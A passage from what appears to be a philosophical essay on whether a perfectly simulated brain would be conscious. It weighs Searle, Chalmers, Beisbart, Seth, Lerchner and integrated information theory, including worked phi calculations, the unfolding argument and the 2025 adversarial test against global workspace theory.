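Searle concedes less. He says people treat computers as a special case because they think brains and computers both process information, while fires and rainstorms don't. If processing information includes knowing what it means, computers don't do it. A computer that prints "4" when you type "2 plus 2 equals" doesn't know that "4" means four. If it doesn't include that, stomachs and hurricanes process information too, since we can describe them as taking something in and turning it into something else. Searle's point weakens the comparison with multiplication, at least for someone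 who agrees that the digits are numbers only because we read them that way. But it doesn't make multiplication more like rain, since people who use a calculator accept its answers as real products, not simulated ones.

A third reader replaced the word "qualia" in dfranke's argument with "really good poems". A poem has no mass or velocity, and a Shakespeare sonnet is the same sonnet whether it is written in pencil, ink or skywriting smoke. It isn't a physical phenomenon in the way that gravity is, but nobody thinks it is supernatural. The reader asked why qualia couldn't be like that. If they were, dfranke would be wrong to suppose that they must be either physical phenomena or the work of a soul, and a simulator could produce them just as it could produce a really good poem.

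dfranke replied that a poem needs some medium before anyone can experience it, and that the experience differs with the medium. The reader answered that watercolour can pass for India ink, and that someone in a simulation, if asked about a simulated ink copy, might well say it looked like ink.

The poem is a risky example for a functionalist, though. A sonnet left in a drawer for a century is still a sonnet. If pain were like that, a printed record of someone's brain states would contain their pain, and functionalists don't usually believe this. Kanai and Ma, who defend the possibility of simulated consciousness, say that neither a static description of a brain nor a film of one is conscious. Multiplication is a better comparison because a machine has to carry it out.

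Kanai and Ma also accept that the objection from simulation is right about lookup tables with arbitrary labels, and may be right about devices that copy only a person's outward behaviour. They think the mistake is to generalise from these cases to every artificial system. They would ask which causal organisation the machine really has, instead of whether simulated water is wet. That is a better question about the machine, but the answer settles whether anyone is in pain only if pain depends on causal organisation.

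How convincing these comparisons are depends on what the reader already thinks pain is. The comparison with a storm will convince people who already think a particular kind of matter produces pain, and the comparison with multiplication will convince people who already think pain is something a system carries out. To make progress, each side needs a reason that doesn't come from its favourite example.

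### Which properties of the brain matter

Chalmers and Searle argued about how brains cause consciousness in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books in May 1997, after Searle had reviewed Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind*. Chalmers counted at least ten places where the review said that brains cause consciousness, and complained that this only stated the problem. The claim is compatible with his own view, since other things might cause consciousness too. He wanted to know which of the brain's properties are responsible, and by what laws. Searle says that a conscious system must have the right causal powers, but Chalmers replied that these turn out to be the powers to produce consciousness, which makes the claim true but unhelpful.

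Searle replied that general anaesthetics and blows to the head make people unconscious by interfering with certain processes in the brain, and that people wake up when some of those processes start again. He concluded that an explanation of consciousness should, at least at first, mention things like synapses, peptides and ion channels. He added that there could in principle be an artificial brain, just as there are artificial hearts, and that scientists might later find more general principles that do not refer to the biology.

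The anaesthetic is good evidence that consciousness depends on what neurons do, but it can't show whether they matter because of their chemistry or their organisation, since the drug disrupts both. The artificial heart doesn't settle this either. We call it a heart because it pumps blood, and a simulated heart pumps none, which supports Searle's view. But we know what an artificial heart has to do. As Chalmers complained, nobody can yet specify what an artificial brain has to do, except by saying that it must cause consciousness.

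In a further reply on his website, Chalmers agreed that living creatures with certain nervous systems are the only things we know to be conscious. He said this means we don't know whether other things are conscious, not that they lack consciousness. He also gives a positive argument, in which someone's neurons are replaced with silicon chips while the brain's functional organisation stays the same. The person would keep insisting that nothing had changed. If their experience had changed enormously, they would have failed to notice, which Chalmers finds too implausible.

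Searle thinks the argument begs the question, because a person whose neurons were replaced with silicon might notice what was happening and be unable to say so, like someone trapped in a body they can't control. He mentions patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, who can be fully conscious while behaving like people who are unconscious. Chalmers answers, convincingly, that these patients match unconscious people only in behaviour, since a great deal is going on inside their heads. He adds that the trapped person would require a bizarre and arbitrary law connecting physical states with beliefs. Under that law, replacing neurons with silicon would produce the horrified thought "I can't speak", although nothing in the brain's organisation corresponded to it.

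This is the best independent reason on the functionalist side, although Chalmers doesn't think pain is just a functional state. He holds that experience is something beyond the physical facts, and that a law of nature ties it to functional organisation. So someone can agree with Searle that pain is more than a causal role and still expect the simulated person to feel it.

But even if the argument succeeds, it only shows that a head full of chips would be conscious. Each chip replaces a neuron and has the same connections to its neighbours. An ordinary computer that simulates a brain doesn't contain parts connected in this way.

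### What kind of model a simulation is

Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, argues that the difference between a simulation and what it simulates undermines Bostrom's argument. He grants for the sake of argument that any matter with the right structure will be conscious, but doubts that a computer acquires that structure by simulating a brain.

According to Beisbart, a computer simulation can involve four kinds of model. It includes a mathematical model, made of equations, and usually a fictional model, which is the imagined system the equations describe. Any pictures or films that show its results are a pictorial model. The computer itself is a material model, as a small car in a wind tunnel is a material model of a large one. Only the computer is a serious candidate for consciousness, because equations and imagined brains aren't physical things that could feel anything, and a film of brain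 activity leaves out far too much.

To find out how much the computer resembles the brain, Beisbart supposes that it prints a full description after each moment of simulated time. Let c₁ and c₂ be the states of the computer just before two successive printouts. A mapping φ takes each computer state to the state of the model that the printout describes, and a mapping ψ takes each state of the model to the class of brain states that fit the description. If the simulation is accurate, both mappings preserve the order of events, so that

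ψ(φ(c₂)) follows ψ(φ(c₁)).

The states of the computer as a whole therefore correspond over time to the states of the brain as a whole. Beisbart calls this analogy "extremely thin" because it doesn't relate how the computer's parts affect one another to how the brain's parts affect one another.

The world of three cells illustrates Beisbart's point. In the machine with three wires, the detector's wire acts on the reporter's wire, just as the detector acts on the reporter. On an ordinary PC, the processor copies the detector's digit from memory into a register, a small temporary store, and then writes it into the reporter's place. The instructions for doing this are also in memory and help to cause the result, but nothing in the cell world corresponds to them. The program may also store the detector's digit in different places at different times. Beisbart's own example is a simulation of many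 particles. A particle moves because all the others exert forces on it, whereas the number that stands for its position changes because of a few registers and the stored program.

Beisbart then presents a dilemma about the computer states that correspond to conscious states of the brain. Described in an engineer's terms, these states have no simple feature in common, so if the computer is conscious only when it is in one of them, consciousness depends on a highly artificial property. Beisbart compares this property to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which covers things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. We don't expect laws of nature to mention grue. But if consciousness depends only on the computer's natural properties, then a computer that simulates a brain is no different in kind from one that simulates a galaxy, and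 it would be incredible for one to be conscious and the other not.

A functionalist can reply that this requires too much of the parts. If someone changes the detector's digit on the PC, wherever the program is storing it, the reporter's digit changes at the next step and the false alarm then dies away, exactly as in the cell world. One digit really depends on the other, even though the dependence runs through a register and a stored instruction. Beisbart anticipates something like this reply in a note, where he says that the brain and the computer don't share the more demanding, part-by-part organisation that Chalmers describes, at least if the parts have to be natural ones. So the disagreement is over whether a digit that moves around in memory can be a part of the right kind. If it can, the functionalist has to explain why picking it out isn't just a way of interpreting the machine.

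Beisbart sets aside special hardware whose components are connected like neurons, which he says might be similar enough to the brain. So on his view, whether the simulated person feels anything could depend on how the computer running the simulation is built. Consciousness also depends on the hardware according to integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a physical system's own causal structure.

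### Seth and the living brain

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. The view doesn't require life to be based on carbon. Seth uses the rainstorm example more cautiously than Searle does. He says that simulating something is guaranteed to produce it only if computation is enough to produce it. Computation is enough for calculation but not for rain or digestion, which we define partly by materials such as water and food. It is enough for consciousness only if computational functionalism is true. He thinks the reply that a simulated storm is wet for simulated people fails because it assumes that those people can feel things.

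That puts the burden of proof on functionalists. To make their view less plausible, Seth first contrasts brains with computers. Engineers design computers so that the same software gives the same result on different hardware, but brains have no clean division between software and hardware. Nitric oxide, which neurons use for signalling, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons may also fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals, which would make their signals part of their own upkeep.

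These details are a problem for Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips. If no chip could do everything that a neuron does, the replacement would change the person's organisation, and might change their behaviour too. Seth also repeats Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the substrate, it would change as the chips went in. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing it as a change.

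Seth's positive case starts from predictive processing, a theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. On this theory, what we perceive is the brain's current best guess about what causes those signals. Predictions about the inside of the body mainly serve to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks these predictions also underlie emotions and moods, which would explain why emotions and moods feel good or bad.

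Even single cells regulate themselves in this way, constantly rebuilding their own materials and boundaries. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't make itself. Seth connects the cell to perception through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how systems keep themselves in existence. Under certain assumptions, resisting decay involves reducing errors in predicting sensory signals. A cell staying alive and a brain perceiving the world would then be doing versions of the same thing, and consciousness might depend on the living process from which both arise.

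The point about nitric oxide doesn't count against a perfect simulation, because the simulation tracks every molecule of it and the simulated neurons fire to protect themselves just as the originals do. The point about life is harder for a functionalist to dismiss. Simulated cells rebuild their simulated membranes, but the simulated person's survival also depends on the host machine, which doesn't rebuild itself or try to survive. When a fan breaks, a technician has to replace it.

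Even so, it isn't clear why this should decide whether the simulated person feels anything. Seth argues that emotions feel as they do because the body's predictions serve to keep it within safe limits. The simulated person's predictions do the same for a simulated body. A functionalist could accept nearly all of Seth's theory and treat it as a description of the organisation that consciousness needs. To rule that out, Seth would also have to show that the metabolism must be real, which his theory suggests but doesn't establish. He says that his arguments do not disprove computational functionalism.

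### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner wants a stronger conclusion than the biological view, which he says remains empirical and doesn't identify the basic logical mistake in computational functionalism. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but he states that the paper doesn't represent his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

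1. Physical processes are continuous. The voltage on a wire, for example, passes through every value between 0 and 5.
2. A computation uses a finite set of symbols, so someone has to decide which physical states count as which symbol.
3. Only an active agent that already has experiences can do this. Lerchner calls such an agent a mapmaker.
4. Computation therefore depends on experience, and can't be what produces it.

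From this, Lerchner distinguishes simulation from instantiation. Simulation mimics behaviour and runs on what he calls vehicle causality, where a vehicle is the physical thing that carries a symbol. In the machine with three wires, 5 volts on the second wire raises the third because of the voltage, whether we take it to mean "carbon", "pain" or nothing. Instantiation depends on a system's own physical constitution and runs on content causality. On a natural reading, this means the original groans because of the pain itself, not because of a state that someone has labelled "pain".

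If Lerchner is right, no amount of detail could make a simulated person conscious, since even a perfect simulation is still a computation. His argument doesn't require consciousness to be biological, however. He accepts that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical makeup, but never because of the program it runs.

The distinction is clear for wires that we have labelled ourselves, but harder to apply to the brain. A neuron fires because of the electrical charge across its membrane, and it would fire whatever its firing stood for. If that is vehicle causality, then the original person's groan is also produced by vehicle causality. Lerchner can answer that the brain's physical makeup also makes some of its activity an experience, while a program doesn't make any of a computer's activity an experience. But that is very close to what Searle said in 1980, and functionalists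 will ask what about the brain's makeup makes the difference.

*Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* finds some of Lerchner's concepts clarifying but calls it absurd to say that machine consciousness is impossible, arguing that there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner could agree that brains aren't magical, since he leaves room for conscious machines of the right physical kind.

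Mechanistic computationalists raise a more serious difficulty for Lerchner. They hold that a physical system computes only if its mechanism meets certain constraints, so we can't read just any computation into just any object. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner by arguing that a constrained abstraction is still an abstraction, and that a mapmaker must identify which physical systems belong to the same class. It adds that his main target is the idea that computational structure could make machines conscious, not the mechanistic theory of how living brains think.

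But a class can exist before anyone identifies it. Gold was an element long before chemists knew what made it one. Lerchner's argument succeeds only if computations differ from chemical elements in this respect, so that nothing belongs to a class of computations until a mapmaker defines it. Chalmers denied this in 1997, when he wrote that a system which implements a given computation does so as a matter of objective fact.

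## The argument from integrated information theory

An anti-functionalist can accept Chalmers's point that running a computation is an objective fact about a machine. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, identifies consciousness with the causal structure that a physical system has for itself. Two systems can run the same computation with very different causal structures, so the host machine might really run the same computation as a brain and still feel nothing. IIT's advocates can also answer Chalmers's question to Searle about which properties of the brain matter, because they specify the property and have a formula for how much of it a system has.

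### From experience to physical requirements

Most scientific theories of consciousness start from the brain and ask how it could produce experience. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, instead start from the fact that experience exists and list five features, which they call axioms, that they think every conceivable experience has. For each axiom they state a postulate, a corresponding requirement on the physical system that has the experience. The postulates concern cause-effect power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them. An experimenter can investigate this power by setting the parts of a system to various states and watching what happens next.

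| Feature of every experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|
| Intrinsicality: it exists for itself, not for an observer | It makes a difference to itself |
| Information: it is this experience and no other | Its present state picks out a specific cause and effect within it |
| Integration: it is a single whole | The whole does this in a way that separate parts could not |
| Exclusion: it has a definite border | A definite set of parts does this, no more and no fewer |
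| Composition: it has a structure | Subsets of its parts have their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

When you look at your bedroom, you see the left and right sides together. Tononi and Boly infer from this that a conscious system can't consist of two independent halves. They also infer that conscious systems can't overlap, from the fact that your view stops at the edge of your visual field. IIT therefore identifies a conscious system with the most integrated set of parts, called a complex, and rules out any system that overlaps with it. Two people in conversation affect each other, so the pair is somewhat integrated. But each brain contains a complex that is far more integrated than the pair, so IIT implies that the pair doesn't form a third mind.

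The current version of the theory uses two measures. The first, φ, is how much a set of parts constrains its own past and future beyond what the parts do separately, and it determines which sets are complexes. The second, Φ, is the sum of the contributions of all the causes and effects inside a complex and their overlaps, and it measures the amount of consciousness. The pattern these causes, effects and overlaps form determines the character of the experience, so feeling a sore toe and seeing a bedroom would be two different patterns.

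### Two units by hand

The full calculation is practical only for very small networks, but two units are enough to show the idea. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, quotes Tononi's definition of integrated information as what a set of elements generates "above and beyond the information generated by its parts". The formula has changed several times, and the example below uses David Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 version, which measures only information about the past.

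Let A and B each hold 0 or 1, and let each take the other's previous value at every step. Their present state is (1, 0). If we knew nothing about the present, all four earlier states would be equally likely. The present state leaves only (0, 1), and going from four possibilities to one gives 2 bits of information.

Now cut the connections and feed each unit random values instead. A's present value says nothing about its own earlier value, because A only ever copied B. The same goes for B, so the separated parts still leave all four earlier states equally likely. Let p(s) be the probability of an earlier state s according to the whole, and q(s) its probability according to the separated parts. Then

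φ = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / q(s)].

Here p is 1 for the state (0, 1) and q is ¼, so φ = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

If each unit copied itself instead, we could still work out the pair's earlier state completely from its present one. But we could also work out each unit's earlier state from its own present state alone, so q would also be 1 and φ would be log₂ 1, which is 0. This means the units would be two separate things, even though we describe them as a pair.

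A pair of units with one-way influence shows why the formula changed. Suppose something outside the pair sets A, and B copies A. A's earlier value can be inferred from B's present value, but neither unit's earlier value can be inferred from its own present value, so the 2008 formula gives 1 bit. The current formula also takes the future into account and considers each direction of influence separately. It gives 0 because B has no effect on A. More generally, according to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a purely feed-forward system, in which influence never loops back, always has a φ of zero and cannot be conscious.

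### The same steps with different wiring

This rule has a surprising consequence for isomorphism. The states of A and B, the pair that swaps values, can be encoded in a second machine with units C and D. C is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match, while D has the same value as A. Swapping values doesn't change whether A and B differ, so C never changes. D flips at each step if C is 1 and otherwise stays the same.

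| Swapping pair (A, B) | Next state | Second machine (C, D) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The states and steps match one for one, so the isomorphism equation holds. But C affects D, and D never affects C. On the current version of IIT, the swapping pair has a tiny amount of experience and its perfect copy has none. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, present systems of this kind as a problem for the theory.

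A functionalist can fairly reply that the second machine isn't a good enough copy. In the state (0, 0), changing only A from 0 to 1 corresponds to changing both C and D, so the states match but the parts don't. Someone who requires matching parts can therefore agree with IIT about this case. A computer that keeps a separate number for each part of what it simulates is a harder case.

### Real and simulated Φ

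Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, consider a computer that simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They compare Φ to mass. Simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer, and they argue that simulating a brain likewise produces only a simulated Φ. An operator could use a perfect simulation to calculate the simulated brain's Φ correctly, but the result would be a fact about the brain, just as the star's calculated mass is a fact about the star.

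So far, this is the same as dfranke's argument about Jupiter, but with a larger object. Tononi and Koch add that the computer running the simulation is as real as the brain, so it has a Φ of its own. Calculating that Φ would require identifying the machine's real components, such as its transistors, and working out how each affects the others. They suspect that the machine would break down into many tiny complexes with very low Φ, because each component in a digital circuit connects directly to only a few others. These complexes would also exist at the very fast timescale of the computer's clock. In principle, a Turing machine, a device with a long tape and a single moving head, could do the work of any digital computer. All the causal power would then be in the head, which follows one instruction at a time.

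This is a better argument than the comparison with a star, because it concerns the host machine itself and doesn't rely on the word "simulation". It also gives the anti-functionalist a hardware difference to look for that might distinguish the simulated person from the original. In 2014, however, the claim that a computer has low Φ was only a suspicion.

### A computer of 117 units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested the argument on a computer small enough to analyse. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up and results in more detail. The target system, which the computer simulates, has four units called P, Q, R and S, each either on or off. The computer has 117 units and is a miniature version of an ordinary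 stored-program computer. Four of its registers hold the current states of P, Q, R and S, and its program holds the rules by which the target changes. A multiplexer, which works as a selector switch, combines the current states with the rules to find the next state, and a clock controls when the registers update.

The computer needs eight updates to compute one step of the target. Its four registers, read after every eighth update, show exactly the target's sequence of states. By the standard of the isomorphism equation, this is a perfect simulation of a very small world, with a place in memory for each part of that world.

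The two systems have very different causal structures. The target's four units form a single complex, with a Φ that is high for such a small system. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Whatever state it is in, it breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

IIT allows several small units, such as logic gates, to count as one larger unit. Tononi and Koch think the relevant units in a human brain are probably neurons over about a tenth of a second, not molecules over a nanosecond. Marshall and colleagues report that grouping the computer's units doesn't change the result, because the groups that qualify as units don't line up with P, Q, R and S, and too much of the computer's activity has to pass through a few bottlenecks.

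Much depends on what qualifies as a larger unit. Such a unit must itself be integrated, on the principle that you can't build a system with its own causal power out of components that lack it. A functionalist is most likely to disagree with this requirement. The reply to Beisbart applies again, because the number stored for P does affect the others, even though it does so through a clock and a selector switch.

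The researchers then replaced the target with four differently connected units, W, X, Y and Z, which follow a simple rule known as Rule 110. The new target had a very different causal structure, but the computer's causal structure hardly changed, because it depends on how the computer was built, whatever it is simulating. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) makes the same point about computers in general, which would probably break into many parts regardless of the software. Beisbart had argued that it would be incredible if a computer became conscious when it switched from simulating a galaxy to simulating a brain, and IIT gives a reason why it wouldn't.

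This study shows what follows if IIT is true. It did not measure experience, and could not have. Marshall and colleagues say the same design could grow to any size, and so simulate any target, while its causal structure stayed just as simple. Findlay and colleagues are more cautious about people, concluding that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without having our experience.

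### Machines that could be conscious

According to IIT, consciousness doesn't require neurons or life. *What we are is more than what we do* says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Tononi and Koch see no reason why neuromorphic hardware, whose physical circuits imitate the connections of a brain, could not one day approach our level of consciousness. On IIT, the person in Chalmers's thought experiment whose neurons are replaced by chips might therefore stay conscious, provided the chips affected one another as the neurons did.

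So under IIT, the same simulated person could feel pain in a toe on one machine and not on another, while complaining identically on both. For Searle and Seth, too, the answer would depend on the hardware, but IIT specifies more exactly what to look for in it.

Marshall and colleagues plan to analyse a neuromorphic computer while it simulates another system, and list three possible outcomes. The computer might have hardly any causal structure of its own, a rich structure that matches the simulated system's, or a rich structure unrelated to what it is simulating. In the third case, a computer simulating a person would be conscious, but not in the way the simulated person claims to be.

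### The unfolding argument

The evidence for IIT comes from human brains. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, yet people who lose nearly all of it don't report losing any consciousness. IIT explains this by the cerebellum's structure, which consists of small modules that work largely independently. Researchers have also sent magnetic pulses into the cortex and measured how complex the electrical response is. It is complex in people who are awake, and much simpler in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia. Tononi and Koch report that a measure based on this test had distinguished the conscious from the unconscious state in every individual tested so far. (The measure is inspired by Φ, but isn't Φ itself.)

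Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, argue that no such evidence can support IIT. Their argument has four premises.

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that rest on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent network, which has loops, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart unless it looks at their internal workings.
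4. We can't treat any internal activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because how the brain produces consciousness is what we want to find out.

The second premise rests on a mathematical result about what networks can compute. Roughly, a loop can be removed by making a copy of the network for each moment of time, with each copy feeding the next. This usually takes many more units, but the outputs stay the same. According to IIT, the unfolded network has a Φ of zero and so is not conscious, even though it gives the same reports as the original. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is either false or beyond the reach of science, because its advocates must give up the theory if they accept that the unfolded network is conscious, and no experiment could show that they are right if they deny it.

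In the paper's example, a surgeon replaces the parts of someone's brain that process sound with a feed-forward implant. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient still says that the rain is music to their ears. Conversely, an engineer could add a recurrent part to a feed-forward network and cancel its effect on the output. According to IIT, the network might then experience the smell of ham while reporting that it sees a cat.

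Doerig and colleagues also offer an explanation for the evidence from sleep and anaesthesia. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and loops allow a lot of computation with few neurons. High Φ could therefore accompany wakefulness in humans without being consciousness itself.

Advocates of IIT accept that unfolded networks are possible, and Tononi and Koch call a feed-forward copy of a person a "perfect" zombie. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, replies that the argument leaves out our first-person knowledge. When a healthy adult takes part in an experiment, someone is having the experience and can confirm the report. Nobody can do that for the unfolded network, so its reports don't count equally against the theory. This is a reasonable defence of testing IIT on ourselves and then extending it, as scientists do with other theories, but it provides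 no way to check the extension to cases like a simulated person, where a check would be useful.

The unfolding argument also creates problems for functionalists who use it against IIT. Doerig and colleagues conclude that science must describe consciousness by what it does, not by how it does it. If "what it does" means only outputs, then a lookup table that gave all of a person's answers would be as conscious as the person. Many functionalists don't accept that. Kanai and Ma, for example, count a system's internal mechanisms as well as its outputs. Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that theories based on function can fail the same falsifiability tests as theories based on causal structure. The unfolding argument may show that IIT's conclusion about the simulated person is untestable, but it gives no positive reason to think that this person feels pain.

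### Grids with a very high Φ

Another objection is that the formula, taken as given, makes some very simple systems conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised it in 2014 in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*. He found simple systems whose Φ grows without limit as they get bigger. Some only multiply their input by a fixed table of numbers. Another example in the same debate is a grid of XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they don't. A big enough grid would have a higher Φ than a human. Doerig and colleagues note that Tononi agreed about the mathematics.

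Tononi also accepted that such a grid would be conscious. IIT's advocates had already attributed some experience to a light sensor connected to a single bit of memory. Albantakis describes work that uses the causal structure of grid-like networks to explain why visual space feels extended, so under IIT it is not absurd that a large grid would experience empty space. She adds that any complete theory must say what is sufficient for consciousness, and that some very simple system will meet that condition. In her view, adding a minimum size or a requirement for living cells just to avoid an awkward result would be unscientific.

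She is right that a theory can't match every intuition. But IIT implies that a grid that does almost nothing could have a richer experience than any human, while a computer that reproduced every event in a human brain would have next to none. A theory with such implications needs very strong support from elsewhere, and the evidence from humans isn't that strong, because it fits several theories.

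In *Integrated Information Theory*, a follow-up post, a reader of Aaronson (2014) suggested that a high Φ might be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The grids would then be no objection, since they could have a high Φ without being conscious. An anti-functionalist could accept this and still hold that a person simulated on an ordinary computer would feel nothing. But this position gives up the identity between experience and causal structure, which was the reason for thinking Φ necessary.

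### The dispute over the axioms

Tononi and Boly think support for the theory comes from its axioms. They argue that each axiom is irrefutable because nobody can conceive of an experience without the feature it describes. For instance, if you try to imagine a flash and a bang as independent parts of one experience, you end up imagining a single experience of both. Albantakis acknowledges that the philosophers Tim Bayne and Kelvin McQueen have criticised this approach.

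Doerig and colleagues point out that the five axioms don't determine a unique formula for φ, so someone can accept them all and still doubt what the theory derives from them. Successive versions of the theory support this point. The 2008 formula gave the one-way pair 1 bit and the current one gives it none, although the experience that the axioms describe had not changed.

The step from axioms to postulates matters most for the simulated person. Even if every experience is a single whole, it doesn't obviously follow that the physical parts underneath must form an irreducible whole at the level of transistors. A functionalist could say that an experience is unified because the information in it is available together to the same plans and memories, which a program can arrange on any hardware. Tononi and Boly would answer that such unity exists only for someone describing the program, whereas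 experience exists for itself. That answer also requires the principle that to exist is to have cause-effect power, and the rule about which larger units count, and you can't confirm either by examining your own experience.

### The 2025 test against global workspace theory

IIT's main rival in neuroscience is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Albantakis notes that the theory's advocates generally present it as a form of computational functionalism. If so, a simulated brain with a simulated workspace could be conscious, and the dispute between the two theories seems to be about whether a simulated person would be conscious.

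The Cogitate Consortium held such a contest and published the results in Nature in 2025. Advocates of both theories worked with neutral researchers to agree in advance on the experiment, what each theory predicted and what would count against it. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible pictures, such as faces and objects, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head or, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

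IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would hold the content of the experience and stay synchronised with one another for as long as the picture was visible. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared.

The results partly supported each theory. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture was shown, as IIT predicted, but the researchers didn't find the sustained synchronisation there that IIT also predicted. They found information about the pictures in part of the frontal cortex, as global workspace theory predicted, but that region carried little information about some features of what people saw. The burst of activity that global workspace theory predicted when the picture vanished was mostly missing.

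The missing synchronisation is a real problem for IIT, because interaction between areas is so important to the theory. But the test provides little evidence about simulations. Nobody calculated Φ for any participant, because the calculation is infeasible for a brain. The predictions concerned where and when activity occurs in the human cortex, and they relied on extra assumptions about its anatomy. IIT could be wrong about the back of the cortex and right that consciousness is causal structure, or the other way round. According to an article in Scientific American, the two theories were developed for humans and closely related animals, and they have opposite implications for engineered systems. A perfect simulation of a participant's brain would also reproduce every recording the consortium made, whether or not anyone in the simulation saw a face.

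## Which questions would tell a simulated mind from the original

Functionalists challenge their opponents to name a question relevant to consciousness that would get different answers from the original and the perfectly simulated person. A commenter under *We are not living in a simulation* told dfranke to say exactly what was different "in the relations between simulated things" and then fix it. If the simulated person winced a second too late, for example, the programmers would have a bug to correct, but the delay would not be evidence that simulated people feel nothing.

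In the newest version of the challenge, Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify a causal and computational structure that consciousness depends on and the simulation lacks.

An opponent of the argument needs a question that has different answers for the simulated mind and the original, and whose answer bears on consciousness. It is easy to meet just one of these conditions. The host machine has a serial number and the original doesn't, but nobody thinks serial numbers matter to feeling. Whether someone has fainted does bear on consciousness, but the simulated person faints exactly when the original does. The chance of finding a question that meets both conditions depends on what the question is about.

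### Putting queries to the three cells

An inside query is about how things in the simulated world relate to one another. Suppose the sample in the three-cell world is carbon and the detector hasn't registered it yet. How many steps pass before the reporter announces carbon? The answer is two for both the cells and the wires.

No other inside query would do better. Let q be any question about the state of the world, and let Fⁿ(s) be the state that the world reaches n steps after s. To put q to the machine, we start it in E(s), run it for n steps, decode the result and then ask q. Applying the isomorphism equation n times gives Mⁿ(E(s)) = E(Fⁿ(s)), so

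q(E⁻¹(Mⁿ(E(s)))) = q(Fⁿ(s)).

By definition, a perfect simulation gives the same answer as the world to every question, for every starting state and any number of steps. This also holds for a simulation of a person's brain, so questions asked inside the simulation can't distinguish the simulated person from the original.

A hardware query is about the physical make-up or causal structure of the host machine, which we can then compare with the original's. For example, we can ask whether the part that holds the first value is made of carbon. In the cell world it is, but in the machine that part is a wire.

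A cross-boundary query is about how something simulated interacts with something that isn't. If you swap the sample for a fresh lump of coal, the detector in the cell world registers carbon at the next step, but nothing happens if you lay the coal on the first wire.

Functionalists also can't say that only inside queries matter, even though these cover everything the person thinks, does and says. A reader could answer every inside query about one run of the three cells from the card that records it. A thick enough book, with a page for every opening state and every possible act of tampering, would let the reader answer hypothetical queries too. To deny that such a book about a person would be in pain, functionalists have to ask whether anything in the book changes and whether a change in one part causes a change in another, which are hardware queries.

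Kanai and Ma do this with a system of two variables, x and y. At each step x takes y's old value, and y takes x's old value, flipped if the input is 1. A table that stores the right output for every possible series of inputs matches the system's behaviour perfectly. But nothing in the table corresponds to y, so nobody can change y and observe the effects.

A comment in *time panpsychism and substrate independence*, a discussion on LessWrong, describes three steps away from a physical system and what is lost at each. Replacing the system with a computation loses the physics. Replacing the computation with a copy of its behaviour loses what it would have done under other conditions. Replacing that copy with a run that nobody carries out loses the event itself. The commenter thinks that any of these losses could affect consciousness. Most functionalists agree about the last two, so they need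 a reason to think the loss of physics doesn't matter, and their opponents need a reason to think it does.

### Interactions across the boundary

Most of the famous examples, such as the simulated storm that gets nobody wet, rely on cross-boundary queries. The table compares interactions between two simulated things, between two originals, and between a simulated thing and an original.

| | Both simulated | Both original | One of each |
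|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Simulated coal burns in simulated air and warms a simulated room | Coal burns in air and warms a room | A real match can't light simulated coal |
| Gravity | The simulated Earth holds the simulated Moon in orbit | The Earth holds the Moon in orbit | The simulated Earth doesn't pull on the real Moon |
| Arithmetic | A simulated shopkeeper adds up a simulated bill | A shopkeeper adds up a bill | A simulated shopkeeper can add up your real bill |
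| Conversation | One simulated person talks another out of a bad idea | One person talks another out of a bad idea | Through a loudspeaker, a simulated person can talk you out of a bad idea |
| Pain | A simulated person groans, and a simulated friend brings ice | A person groans, and a friend brings ice | You hear the groan through the loudspeaker and ask the simulated friend to bring ice |

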